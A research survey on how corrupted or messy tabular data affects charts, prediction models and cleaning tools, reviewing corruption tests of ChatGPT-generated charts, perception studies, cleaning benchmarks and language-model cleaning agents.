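Saber and Fariha (2024), in *Formative Study for AI-assisted Data Visualization*, ran a small, early corruption test on charts drawn with code written by ChatGPT. They planned to make 400 corrupted charts by injecting eight kinds of fault into each of ten clean datasets and drawing five charts for each combination. The work was part of a ten-week undergraduate research program, and this phase only started in week seven. The write-up covers 20 corrupted charts, made by injecting four kinds of fault into one dataset about popular songs on Spotify and drawing five charts for each.

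All five charts worked on the clean table. The next table shows what changed when Saber and Fariha ran them again on corrupted versions.

| Fault | Bar chart | Line graph | Word cloud | Heat map | Pie chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% missing | Minor changes | Little change | Some artists too prominent, some names garbled | Different top ten | Different shares and ranking |
| Duplicated rows | Fewer songs shown | Slight changes | Some artists too prominent | Inflated totals for some artists | Different shares and ranking |
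| Inconsistent names | Some songs shown twice | No change | No noticeable change | Some artists split or left out | Slightly different shares, new artists in the top ten |
| Mixed data types | Empty, then an error | Error | Slightly different name sizes | Error | Error |

Mixing text and numbers in the streams column prevented four of the five charts from being produced. The other faults prevented none, but they caused silent errors in many of the charts. For instance, when rows were duplicated, copies of the same song took up places in the bar chart and pushed other songs out.

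Some of the charts that barely changed are weak evidence of robustness because they didn't use the corrupted data. The line graph didn't use the names that had been made inconsistent. The word cloud was based on artists' names, and the mixed data types were in the numbers. Some names still came out slightly larger, which is harder to explain. A second word cloud drawn from the clean table would have shown whether the software varies the sizes even when the data is the same.

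The study also provides little evidence about whether ChatGPT detects faults. In the earlier phases, Saber and Fariha gave it only the first five rows of each table. If a tester alters 15% of the names at random, there is a 44% chance (0.85⁵) that none of the first five is affected. They describe running the charts again for the corrupted Spotify tables, which suggests that they reused existing code. If so, the results show how that code handles unexpected faults, and ChatGPT had no chance to detect them before writing it.

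One person judged the charts by eye, without a numerical measure, so it is unclear how large a "minor" change was. Saber and Fariha describe only one corrupted version for each fault, so the results may depend on which songs the fault affected. They also give no rate for the duplicates or the mixed data types.

The supposedly clean baseline table also contained garbled characters, which Saber and Fariha removed from the artists' names. They came back in the test with missing data, so the changes in that word cloud reflect both the missing data and the garbled characters. The bar chart is hard to compare across tests. It shows artists in the description of the clean results but songs in the descriptions of two corrupted versions, so it may not have been the same chart throughout.

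### The same study's clean and naturally messy data

Before the corruption tests, Saber and Fariha asked ChatGPT for ten charts of a clean table of US 911 calls. Six failed on the first attempt. Three stopped with an error, and three ran but had visible flaws, such as postal codes with decimal points. All six worked on the second attempt. Since more than half of the charts failed at first on clean data, a single failure on corrupted data wouldn't be good evidence that the corruption caused it.

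They then asked for six charts of the Metropolitan Museum of Art's public catalog, which is naturally messy. These took an average of 4 attempts, compared with 1.6 for the emergency calls. The difference can't be due to data quality with any certainty, because the tables and most of the charts were different, but several of the problems clearly came from the data:

- A histogram put every artwork at the year 0, partly because the dates included entries such as "ca. 1850" and "1850-80".
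- A pie chart of cultures had separate slices for "Japan" and "Japanese", and for "Greek" and "Attic", which is a type of Greek art.
- A map left out the United States because the mapping software knew it only as "United States of America".

The pie chart looked correct at first. Saber and Fariha found its mistakes by reading through the catalog, and they told ChatGPT about each new problem. The map took about five hours of work with ChatGPT and another two days of matching place names by hand, and many places were still wrong or missing.

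These faults are much harder to fix than the ones in the Spotify test. A single command can undo random changes in capitalization, but grouping "Attic" with "Greek" takes some knowledge of art history, and an entry such as "American or French" has no single right category. The Spotify test, with its injected faults, therefore probably underestimates the work that real data requires. But the museum's catalog has no clean version, so Saber and Fariha couldn't measure how accurate the finished charts were.

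### Choosing a design from faulty data

In *ChartDesign*, Ansari, Bansal and Zhou (2026) trained small language models on 2,118 charts from Pew Research Center reports and scientific papers. Given a table, the models predict design features for a chart, such as its type, orientation, labels and bar spacing. The researchers then tested how much accuracy fell when the tables had faults.

| Fault | Fall for the trained model (points) | Fall for an untrained model (points) |
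|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% of cells missing | About 7 | About 15 |
| 20% of values replaced with random numbers | About 7 | About 15 |
| Irregular file, with missing column headers and extra blank lines | About 9 | About 18 |

The trained model's advantage is probably larger than it looks, because it also started from a higher score. Qwen-3, one of the models, scored 52% on clean tables from Pew before training and 84% after. From those starting scores, a fall of 7 points would be 8% of the trained model's score, and a fall of 15 points would be 29% of the untrained model's.

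However, these scores only measure whether the model picked the same design as the person who made the original chart, not whether the chart is accurate. A bar chart that wrongly puts Orbit ahead of Nova could get full marks if it had the right orientation, title and spacing.

Many design choices don't depend much on the numbers. When Ansari and colleagues hid all the numbers and left only the column names and axis titles, the model still got the chart type and orientation right about 56% of the time, compared with 92% for the full table. A column of dates, for example, suggests a line chart whatever values go with it. The irregular files may have done the most harm because they were the ones that lost their column headers.

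### Tests for misleading charts

*Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) studies "mirages", charts that seem to support a conclusion until somebody looks more closely at the chart, the data or the analysis. A chart that fails to appear or looks broken isn't a mirage, because it wouldn't convince anybody. So the Spotify charts that failed with an error weren't mirages, but a heat map that split one artist in two would be.

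One example uses a real table of energy use by country. A line graph of total energy use falls sharply in 2012 because many countries have no figure for that year, but a reader could mistake the fall for a worldwide turn towards saving energy. Plotting the average instead makes the line rise sharply, which is also misleading, because the only countries with 2012 figures are members of the OECD, mostly wealthy countries that use more energy.

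A single fault can push the two lines in opposite directions. Suppose two rich countries use 50 units of energy each and eight poorer ones use 5 each. The total is 140 and the average is 14. If only the rich countries report the next year, and no country's energy use changes, the total falls to 100 and the average rises to 50.

McNutt and colleagues propose finding mirages with metamorphic testing, a method that programmers use when they don't know the correct output of a program. The tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For charts, the test passes if

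v(α(x)) ≈ ω(v(x))

x is the data and the chart instructions, and v is the software that draws the chart. α is the change to the data, and ω is the change the tester expects in the picture. If the picture should stay the same, ω does nothing. The tester also has to decide what counts as "the same", such as nearly identical pixels or bars in the same order.

A chart can fail in two ways. The picture may change a lot when the data hasn't changed in any important way, or it may stay the same when the data has. The researchers built four tests for these problems:

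| Test | Change to the data | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | Put the rows in a different order | Nearly the same picture | Some marks are hiding others |
| Bootstrap | Redraw the rows behind each bar at random, allowing repeats | Bars usually in the same order | The order depends on a few unusual rows |
| Contract records | Cut every bar to the number of rows in the smallest one | Bars usually in the same order | Some bars have too little data for a fair comparison |
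| Randomize | Reassign the values to categories at random | A clearly different chart | The original difference may be noise |

The last three tests involve chance, so the program repeats them many times. For the randomize test, the size of the gap between bars is more useful than their order. If two bars are based on equal numbers of rows, random reassignment produces the original order about half the time, however large the real difference was.

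McNutt and colleagues tried their tests on 600 artificial datasets. They plotted each dataset's two groups as bars showing the averages. They varied the second group's average, number of rows, outliers or spread, at five levels each, and ran every test 100 times per dataset. They left out the shuffle test, which had no effect on these charts. In general, the bar heights became less stable as the data got worse.

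This is encouraging, but it isn't a detection rate. A practical tool would need a threshold for how much instability triggers a warning, and McNutt and colleagues don't set one. A low threshold would catch more mirages but raise more false alarms. They also didn't test whether the warnings would help people read the charts more accurately.

None of the four tests is designed to catch a split name. Redrawing the rows under "Nova" can't recover the streams filed under "nova". A fifth test, using the same method, could convert every name to lower case and draw the chart again. If capitalization carries no meaning, the bars should keep their heights. In the example, Nova's bar would rise from 85 to 100 and return to first place, which would expose the fault.

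These tests don't need a clean table, so an analyst can run them on real data before publishing a chart. A corruption experiment could measure how many mirages the tests catch and how often they wrongly flag a sound chart.

### What people notice in faulty charts

If readers could reliably see faults in a chart, silent errors would matter less. Correll, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Looks Good To Me*, tested this with a method similar to a police lineup. They showed people 20 small charts at a time, each of 50 data points. Nineteen were random samples from the same bell-shaped distribution, and one had a fault. The viewers knew which of three types of fault to look for:

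- a gap, where the points closest to some value were missing
- a spike, where many points had exactly the same value
- outliers, where a cluster of points was far from the rest

The researchers recruited 32 people and excluded two who got all the practice questions wrong. Each person saw 81 lineups, which covered three faults, three fault sizes, three types of chart and three settings for each chart. Participants found the faulty chart 48.6% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Individual scores ranged from 11% to 85%.

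Spikes were the easiest to find (58.8%), followed by outliers (48.6%) and gaps (38.6%). The type of chart made a clear difference for gaps and outliers:

| Fault | Dot plot | Histogram | Density plot (a smooth curve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 46.8% | 25.5% | 43.5% |
| Outliers | 41.7% | 39.8% | 64.3% |

The settings mattered even more. Viewers found the gap in a histogram only 7% of the time when it had seven bars, the number a common rule of thumb gives for 50 points, and 36% of the time when it had 14. A wide bar covers the gap and some of the points on either side, so the missing points only make the bar a little shorter. The rule is the default in R, a popular statistics language, so code that keeps the default settings could easily hide missing data.

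No chart setting was best for showing every kind of flaw. Smoothing a density plot more heavily hid gaps and spikes but made outliers easier to see. Plotting the same column several times with different settings is therefore a better check than plotting it once.

These results probably overestimate how often people notice faults in practice. The faults affected 20% to 40% of the points, and the viewers knew that one of the charts was faulty. Somebody reading a report usually sees one chart, with no warning that it might be faulty. But the viewers knew nothing about the subject of the data, and an expert might recognize an impossible value immediately. Faults in the design of a chart seem hard to notice too. Correll, Hopkins and Satyanarayan found in *VisuaLint* that nearly all of their 62 participants had difficulty identifying errors in how charts were constructed.

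In *Where's My Data?*, Song and Szafir (2018) studied what happens when people know that data is missing. They recruited 303 people for four experiments with line graphs and bar charts of tweets per minute over an hour. They removed 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the 60 values completely at random and filled the gaps with zeros, the average of the remaining values, or points on a straight line between the neighboring values (interpolation). They also varied how the charts marked the missing values. In two of the experiments, participants had to say which half-hour had more tweets on average.

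On the line graphs, people chose the right half-hour 81.2% of the time when values were filled in by interpolation, 76.5% with averages and 70.6% with zeros. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Song and Szafir included the filled-in values when they calculated the right answers. When they left those values out, the gap between interpolation and zeros shrank from 10.6 points to 7.8, but accuracy was still lowest with zeros.

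People were only slightly less confident when missing values were replaced with zeros (an average of 4.35 on a seven-point scale) than when they were interpolated (4.67). Their ratings of the data's quality were a poor guide to their accuracy. They rated it 3.60 when the line graph left out the missing values and 4.53 when it showed estimates with connected error bars, but their accuracy was about the same (74.0% and 76.5%).

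Marking the estimates helped more on bar charts than on line graphs. People were right 83.2% of the time when the estimated bars had a different color and 76.4% when the chart left them out. A missing bar looks like a value of zero, while a missing point on a line graph can leave a visible break. These results are all for values missing at random. If values were instead missing because a computer failed during the busiest minutes, interpolation would hide the peak.

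*Visualizing Missing Data* (Eaton, Plaisant and Drizd, 2005) tested three chart designs on 30 participants. According to Song and Szafir, participants interpreted the charts confidently even when critical data was missing, and the designs made no significant difference to their performance. They preferred charts that explicitly marked the missing values.

Song, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effects of Visualizing Missing Values on Visual Data Exploration*, asked 18 people to choose stocks from a scatterplot of 81 companies. Nine saw estimates with error bars where values were missing. The other nine saw a scatterplot that left out those companies and showed only how many it had left out. The first group tended to stick to their original strategy and said they were confident in their choices, while the second group often had to change their plans. The researchers didn't measure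 whether the first group chose better stocks, so the extra confidence may not have been justified.

### How to measure the damage to a chart

A corruption test for charts needs to measure at least three effects of a fault separately: changes in the plotted values, in their order and in the conclusion a reader draws. A single fault can change these by very different amounts.

The plotted values are the easiest to compare if the tester saves the numbers behind each chart. For a bar chart, a simple measure is the average relative change across the original bars. In the Nova example, one bar falls by 15% and the other doesn't change, so the average change is 7.5%. For a pie chart, the tester can add up the absolute changes in all the shares and divide by two. Moving 15 million of the 190 million streams to a new slice gives 7.9%, which is the share of the pie now in the wrong place.

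To measure how much the order of the bars changed, the tester can calculate the share of pairs of bars that swapped places. A chart with ten bars has 45 pairs, so swapping the top two changes only about 2% of them. A reader may care only about that swap, so it also helps to record whether the top bar changed and how many of the original top ten remain.

The next table shows how the measures can disagree.

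| Fault | Nova and Orbit (millions) | Average change in values | Order | "Who has more streams?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 and 90 | | | Nova |
| 9% of Nova's streams misfiled | 91 and 90 | 4.5% | Same | Nova, but hard to see |
| 15% of Nova's streams misfiled | 85 and 90 | 7.5% | Reversed | Orbit (wrong) |
| Every row duplicated | 200 and 180 | 100% | Same | Nova |

Duplicating every row changes the values by far the most but leaves the answer to this question correct. It would make the answer to "How many streams does Nova have?" wrong. The tester therefore has to choose the question before deciding which chart is the most damaged.

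The most direct way to measure the effect on conclusions is to ask people, as Song and Szafir did. One group could see the clean chart, another a chart with a harmless change, and a third the corrupted chart. All three would answer the same question and rate their confidence. The right answer should come from the recovered table. Each person should see only one version, because someone who sees both the clean and corrupted charts may remember their first answer or notice the difference.

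Comparing pixels is quicker but less reliable. Correll and colleagues wrote a program that searches for chart settings that hide a fault. It does this by minimizing the average color difference between the clean and corrupted charts. Even after they added ten identical values to 50 points, the program found settings that made the two charts look almost the same. But they warn that people judge similarity by larger visual patterns. A new color scheme could change most of the pixels in a bar chart without affecting its meaning, while swapping the top two bars, which does affect the meaning, might change very few.

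The text that accompanies a chart also needs checking. Ni and colleagues asked 100 times for a chart of course ratings and an explanation of what it showed. The explanations scored an average of 68% for matching their charts. The researchers also compared each chart with a reference picture. None of the histograms matched the reference picture's scale, because the histograms cut off some of the values.

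*Do the Numbers Match the Plot?* (2026) presents a system that calculates statistics and then requests charts to check them, for example by looking for outliers or differences between groups. A chart could reveal that a single extreme value is driving an average. It would help less with a name split across several spellings if the statistics and the chart both used the corrupted spellings, because both would show Orbit ahead.

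## Evidence from real dirty data and from cleaning

The results of a corruption test apply to ordinary data only if the injected faults affect the analysis in roughly the same way as real faults. This is hard to check because dirty tables rarely come with a correct version. Researchers therefore tend to clean a dirty table as well as they can and measure whether the analysis improves.

### Fourteen datasets before and after cleaning

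In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) did this for 14 public datasets and seven kinds of prediction model. For each combination of dataset, cleaning method and model, they split the rows into training and test data in 20 ways. They then used a significance test on the 20 pairs of scores to judge whether cleaning had helped, hurt or made no clear difference.

| Error type | Experiments | Cleaning helped | No clear difference | Cleaning hurt |
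|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 294 | 49% | 27% | 24% |
| Wrong labels | 182 | 47% | 38% | 15% |
| Outliers | 560 | 31% | 61% | 8% |
| Inconsistent names | 56 | 12% | 88% | 0% |
| Duplicates | 112 | 11% | 67% | 22% |

Cleaning missing values and wrong labels helped much more often than cleaning duplicates or inconsistent names, but the percentages in this table don't all measure the same thing. The models couldn't train on data with blanks, so Li and colleagues dropped the incomplete rows and used the remaining data as the "dirty" version. The 49% is therefore how often filling in the blanks beat dropping those rows, not how often the blanks did harm.

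The benefit of cleaning wrong labels depended on whether they were in the test set or the training set. Cleaning the test labels raised scores in 75% of experiments, but this only corrects the labels used for scoring and doesn't change the model. Cleaning the training labels, which can improve the model, helped in 19% of experiments and hurt in 22%.

Most of these wrong labels weren't natural either. Only one dataset, Clothing, had real ones, so Li and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in some or all classes of four others. Separating the two groups gives a rare comparison of injected and real faults within one study:

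| Wrong labels | Experiments | Cleaning helped | No clear difference | Cleaning hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected, four datasets | 168 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Real, Clothing | 14 | 21% | 14% | 64% |

When the errors were real, the cleaning program usually made the models worse. The errors did matter, because the models did better with labels corrected by hand than with the best automatic cleaning. One likely reason for the program's poor results is that people tend to mislabel borderline cases, which are also hard for a program to classify, whereas a randomly flipped label often contradicts the rest of its row. But this evidence comes from a single dataset, and all 14 experiments share the same rows.

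Removing duplicates has a similar problem. It sometimes lowered scores because the programs deleted rows that weren't duplicates. The more aggressive of the two detection methods lowered scores in 34% of experiments, while the other, which looked for repeated values in columns that should be unique, did so in 11%. Poor detection therefore partly explains the low benefit in the first table.

### Why natural errors often seem harmless

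Budach and colleagues report that a later study using the CleanML datasets found that most common benchmarks contain few real errors, and that these barely affect predictions even without cleaning. They gave this as a reason for injecting errors instead. The finding could mean that real faults are often harmless, or that the benchmarks are unusually clean.

Real errors seem to be much rarer than injected ones. For *Auto-Test* (2025), a study of error detection, people marked every error they could see in 1,200 columns from spreadsheets found on the web. Only 47 columns (3.9%) contained any. In columns from relational databases, the figure was 3.3%. By contrast, Akella and colleagues injected errors into 10% to 30% of cells. At 10%, a column of 50 cells has a 99.5% chance of containing at least one error.

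The true share of faulty columns is probably higher than 3.9%, because a reviewer can't tell that a salary of 45,000 should have been 54,000. Low error rates don't fully explain the weak effects. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* uses a version of the Company dataset in which 34% of the cells are wrong. Yet when Li and colleagues cleaned the inconsistent names in Company, 10 of their 14 experiments showed no clear difference. If a model gets little information from company names, misspelling them won't affect its results much.

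There is also evidence that benchmarks are too clean. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) describes an influential benchmark whose creators removed missing values and columns with very many categories to keep the comparison simple. Researchers who test models on such tables can't learn how much missing values would hurt the models' performance.

Errors that barely change a model's accuracy can still lead to a bad decision. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined real label errors in the test data of ten standard benchmarks. On the mislabeled examples, larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. If the test sets had contained only slightly more errors, a tester comparing accuracy would have picked the wrong model.

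Both explanations are probably partly right, but neither justifies ignoring errors in general. A few bad cells may have little influence on a prediction model because it is trained on thousands of rows, but a single sale with an extra zero can badly distort a total or an average.

### Errors that imitate real ones

If random faults are too crude, a tester can try to copy the kinds of error that people and software really make. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* presents TableEG, a small language model trained on labeled errors from 12 datasets to create errors, as well as find and correct them.

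The paper compares TableEG with BART, an older rule-based program, on a table of films. BART might change "Forrest Gump" to "Forrest GumX" and a length of "142 min" to "142 mix". TableEG changes the title to "The Truman Show" and the length to "521 min". Somebody copying from the wrong row could easily enter the wrong title, and a spelling check wouldn't catch either of TableEG's mistakes.

To corrupt a new table, the tester chooses the share of cells to change and the mix of error types. The program takes a random piece of the table, and the model picks a cell in it and writes a wrong value. If the cell has already been changed, or the new value equals the old one, the program discards the result. It repeats these steps until it has enough errors.

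The developers measured similarity to real errors in three ways:

- **The kind of change.** A language model represents text internally as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for the wrong value from the list for the correct one describes the change between them. The developers compared each generated change with those of up to 20 real errors that had similar correct values, and kept the closest match.
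- **The columns affected.** For each column, they divided the smaller share of errors by the larger. If a column has 20% of the real errors and 10% of the generated ones, it scores 50%. The final score is the average over all columns.
- **The mix of error types.** They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Measure | TableEG | BART | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
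| Kind of change, average over four datasets | 77.8% | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| Columns affected, Flights | 82.3% | 34.7% | 44.7% |
| Columns affected, Beers | 40.4% | 16.0% | 5.0% |
| Mix of types, Flights (lower is better) | 8.0 | 42.0 | 20.4 |
| Mix of types, Beers (lower is better) | 28.8 | 55.9 | 60.8 |

TableEG did best throughout, but the test favors it. The first measure uses lists of numbers from TableEG's own internal layers, so TableEG is used both to generate the errors and to help score them. Its training data also included Flights and Beers. On two datasets outside that training data, it still led on the first measure, but by less. Some of the "real" errors in the training data are artificial, because they come from Hospital, the benchmark with letters replaced by "x".

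A more independent test is whether error-detection tools score the same on generated and real errors. These are the results for Raha, the best of the three tools tested:

| Dataset | Precision, generated / real | Recall, generated / real | F1 score, generated / real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.81 |
| Movies | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.92 |
| Company | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 0.73 | 0.96 / 0.84 |
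| Marketing | 0.74 / 0.43 | 0.49 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.36 |

The developers describe the scores as closely aligned on nearly all datasets. That is fair for Movies and reasonable for Flights, but not for Company or Marketing. In Company, Raha finds 94% of the generated errors but only 73% of the real ones, so relying on the generated errors would overstate how many it catches. In Marketing, 26% of its warnings about the generated table are false alarms, compared with 57% for the real table.

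Wherever the tools produced results, ranking them by F1 score gave the same order on generated errors as on real ones. TableEG therefore looks useful for choosing a detection tool but not for predicting how well it will work. The developers also didn't train prediction models on the corrupted tables, so their results don't show whether generated errors harm those models as much as real errors do.

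### Agents that repair corrupted tables

Some experiments inject errors into a dataset, have a program repair them and then measure how much of the damage remains. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025) had language-model agents repair three datasets from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. They created their own errors because those in existing benchmarks did too little harm to predictions. Since these errors were designed to be harmful, the benefits of repairing them don't show what cleaning an ordinary table would achieve.

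Each dataset had three systematic faults in its training data. An agent could run Python code, submit a repaired version and see how well a model trained on it performed on clean test data. It could then try again, and its best submission counted. Two data scientists had an hour per dataset for the same task. The table shows gains over the score of a model trained on the dirty data, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the agent.

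| Dataset | One of the faults | Data scientists | Agent, 200,000 tokens | Agent, 2 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | Half of the women who survived are listed as men | 6.2% | 3.69% | 8.88% |
| Meat consumption by country | Landlocked countries eat improbable amounts of fish | 2.5% | 1.51% | 1.79% |
| Hotel bookings | Every 2016 booking was made 10 days earlier than it really was | 0% | 0.08% | 1.90% |

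With the smaller limit, none of the four models tested restored the score to its clean level. The shortfall was large for the meat and hotel data, and no model gained even 1% on the hotel data.

The agents could often spot a value that was implausible by itself or that clashed with the rest of its row, such as "male" for a Titanic passenger called "Mrs." They struggled when a fault was visible only across many rows. None noticed the shift in the 2016 hotel bookings, which they could have found by comparing yearly averages.

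Even when the agents found a fault, they often repaired it badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected the high fish consumption in Afghanistan and Nepal but multiplied the numbers by 0.3 without any statistical basis. In the hotel data, 70% of the entries for Portugal were blank in 2016 and 2017. Portugal was the most common country in the 2015 data, but the agents used this fact in only one run. In the other runs, they typically filled the blanks with "Other".

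The comparison with people is only a rough guide, since it involves two data scientists and an arbitrary time limit. The agents' gains may also be slightly inflated, because three of the four models spent most of their code calls preparing new submissions, and the best of many attempts on the same test data will look good partly by luck. A company without clean test data couldn't give an agent this feedback on its submissions.

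These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer methods do much better on standard cleaning benchmarks. In *TabClean* (2026), a language model writes a reusable program to clean each table. The method's F1 score for repairs was 0.99 on a table of tax records, where an earlier method that used language models scored 0.02. But the tax errors follow regular patterns, such as values in the wrong format, so one rule can fix many cells. Writing such a rule is a different skill from noticing that one year's bookings have shifted.

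Repair programs can also make a table worse while scoring well. *Automatic Data Repair* (Ni, Miao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a table with 10 wrong cells. A program rewrites 100 cells, including those 10, and 80 of the 100 end up correct. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 100%, but the table now has 20 wrong cells instead of 10.

In tests of 12 repair programs on 12 datasets, the programs usually added more errors than they removed. Cleaning could still be worthwhile, because the right program for each table improved later analysis in the vast majority of cases. Faults in meaning, such as a city in the wrong state, were harder to remove than faults in form and did more damage to the analysis.

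### The cost of cleaning clean data

Cleaning a table that has few errors can introduce mistakes that outweigh the benefit. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* for datasets that software extracts from scientific papers. Their own database covers crystals that bend light differently under an applied voltage. The software can lose a decimal point, confuse two units or assign a number to the wrong material.

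To know exactly which values were wrong, they created an artificial set of papers about 400 invented materials, with around 1,300 records. They injected seven kinds of error and trained a model to predict a property of each material. Their cleaning process combines several checks:

1. **Physical rules.** Is the value possible, and does it agree with related quantities in the same paper?
2. **Other papers.** Is it close to what other papers report for the same material?
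3. **Similar materials.** Is it close to what a model trained on the other records predicts?

The process repairs values that are off by a power of ten and removes other suspicious values. At a fault rate of 15%, it caught 81% of the errors, and 85% of the records it flagged were wrong.

The researchers measured prediction error in powers of ten. With no faults and no cleaning, the average error was 0.132, so predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.36. The average error rose by 32% when 15% of the records were wrong and by 47% when 30% were.

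| Fault rate | Error without cleaning | Error with cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.132 | 0.139 |
| 15% | 0.175 | 0.136 |

Cleaning almost closed the gap at 15%. But on error-free data, the check against similar materials flagged 4.5% of the records, and removing them raised the error by about 5%. The check probably flags good records because it measures each one against the typical prediction error, which is small when the data is clean, so unusual but correct values stand out more.

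If the model's error changes steadily between fault rates of 0% and 15%, these figures imply that cleaning starts to help once about 2% of the records are wrong. This threshold applies only to the artificial data, but some of the real company systems that Restat and colleagues examined had error rates well below it. Giving suspicious records less weight in training is safer than removing them. At a fault rate of 15%, it worked nearly as well as removal, with an error of 0.140.

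The case for cleaning is much stronger when the goal is to find the best material. A misplaced decimal point can make an ordinary material look exceptional, so a search for the highest value tends to find the worst errors. In the uncleaned data, 39% of the twenty largest values were errors at a fault rate of 5%, and 89% were errors at a rate of 15%. Cleaning reduced the share at the 15% rate to 1%.

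The real database gave similar results. When Manoj and colleagues skipped the comparison between papers, their model's skill score fell from 0.456 to 0.373. Skill is 1 minus the ratio of the model's error to the error from always guessing the average, so the model's error rose by about 15% if the baseline stayed the same. The check against similar materials flagged 20 of 232 records. About half of the flagged records were legitimate, so the check raised false alarms on roughly 4% of all records, close to the 4.5% in the artificial data.

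The real data also had errors that the researchers' quality checks missed. Of 816 values that the software extracted, the checks accepted 414. The researchers compared 112 accepted values from three papers with a reference they prepared by hand, and found that 30 (27%) were defective. Simple checks that don't need a reference would have caught 21 of the 30. The three papers were old and full of dense tables, so the usual defect rate is probably lower.

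The biggest problem in the real database was conflicting records rather than wrong numbers. Depending on which details are compared, between 39% and 72% of the accepted records had the same material and recorded conditions as another record but a different value. Both values may be correct, because the paper may report them for different conditions that the software failed to record. A model can't learn from identical inputs with different answers, and no cleaning method can recover a detail that wasn't stored. In the artificial data, the checks caught almost all the errors of this general kind, in which a value had lost its context, so that test made the main problem look nearly solved.

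### Different ways to clean the same table

Careful people can also disagree about what the clean version of a table should be. *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) compared how 19 Berkeley graduate students cleaned the same medical dataset, which covers more than 43,000 children with head injuries. Doctors want to use the data to decide which children need a CT scan. Missing a serious injury can be fatal, but unnecessary scans expose children to radiation.

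All the students had the same documentation, including advice from an emergency doctor, but they still had to make many decisions about the data. For instance, a score for consciousness should equal the sum of three smaller scores, but for some children it didn't. A student could drop those children from the data, recalculate the total or leave it alone. The number 92 looks like a disguised missing value but means "not applicable" in many columns, so treating it as missing would throw away information. Some students dropped nearly a third of the children, while others kept fewer than 20% of the columns.

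Rewolinski and Yu then applied the same rule to all 19 tables. The rule recommends a scan if a child shows an altered mental state or signs of certain skull fractures. The false negative rate, which measures missed injuries, ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%. Because the rule was fixed, the entire difference came from how the data were cleaned.

For comparison, they redrew each student's table at random 100 times, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty from a limited sample. The results varied more between students than between the redrawn versions of any one student's table. A few extreme results contributed to this, and some of those may have come from mistakes rather than defensible choices. Even so, an analyst who cleans the data once and reports only the sampling error would appear too certain.

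A corruption test avoids this problem by specifying the intended repair. This makes scoring easy but removes a decision that real analysts have to make.

In *PrepBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models handle such decisions. They collected 306 tasks from weekly exercises for users of Tableau Prep, a program for preparing data. The tables contain problems such as mixed date formats and mismatched column names, and the instructions often leave important choices open.

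In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user wants the average registration fee for a conference, but one researcher appears twice in the same quarter, with fees of $200 and $250. Keeping only the later record gives an average of $250 for that group, while keeping both gives $225. The user hasn't said which records to keep, so the model's response should be a clarifying question.

GPT-5.1-Codex, the best of ten models, solved 54.9% of the tasks. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to remove the ambiguity, it solved 85.3%. Unclear instructions therefore seem to have caused about two-thirds of its failures. Letting the models ask questions helped, but they often asked about the wrong things or missed part of the problem.

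The 85.3% may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same model to check whether the new instructions were clear. OpenAI has since released stronger models. The tasks involve changing a table's form, such as by combining files or standardizing dates, and don't include missing values that a model would have to infer. PrepBench therefore shows how models handle untidy tables, but not whether they can repair false or missing information.

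### Where injected and natural evidence agree and conflict

The two kinds of evidence agree fairly well on which faults matter for predicting categories. Budach and colleagues injected their faults and Li and colleagues mostly used natural ones, but both found that missing values had large effects and that duplicates and inconsistent names had small effects. They also found that wrong labels in the test data can badly distort a model's score.

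Results from injected and natural faults conflict on how much damage to expect and how easy it is to repair. Faults are usually injected at far higher rates than they occur naturally. In CleanML, automatic cleaning worked much better on injected wrong labels than on real ones. The error detector Raha found errors generated by TableEG more easily than real errors in two of four tables. Results from injected faults may therefore exaggerate both the harm errors do and how well software can fix them.

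Studies of natural errors have a different weakness. If cleaning a table doesn't change the result, it is hard to tell without the correct values whether the errors were harmless or the cleaning failed. Injecting faults solves that problem but can't show how often a fault occurs in practice. The harmful patterns that SAVAGE finds may never arise in a particular company's data. Random edits are also unlikely to produce ambiguous entries like those in the Metropolitan Museum's catalog.

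A company that has corrected a table by hand and kept the original can compare real faults with injected ones. It could train one model on the corrected table, one on the original, and one on a copy of the corrected table injected with the same types of fault at the same rate in each column. If the last two models lose about the same amount of accuracy, the injected faults are a reasonable substitute for the real ones in that table and task. If the model trained on the original loses more, MechDetect could help show whether the positions of the real errors are the reason. Having a second person correct the table independently would be worthwhile, because the Berkeley students' results suggest that the choice of corrections could also affect the comparison.
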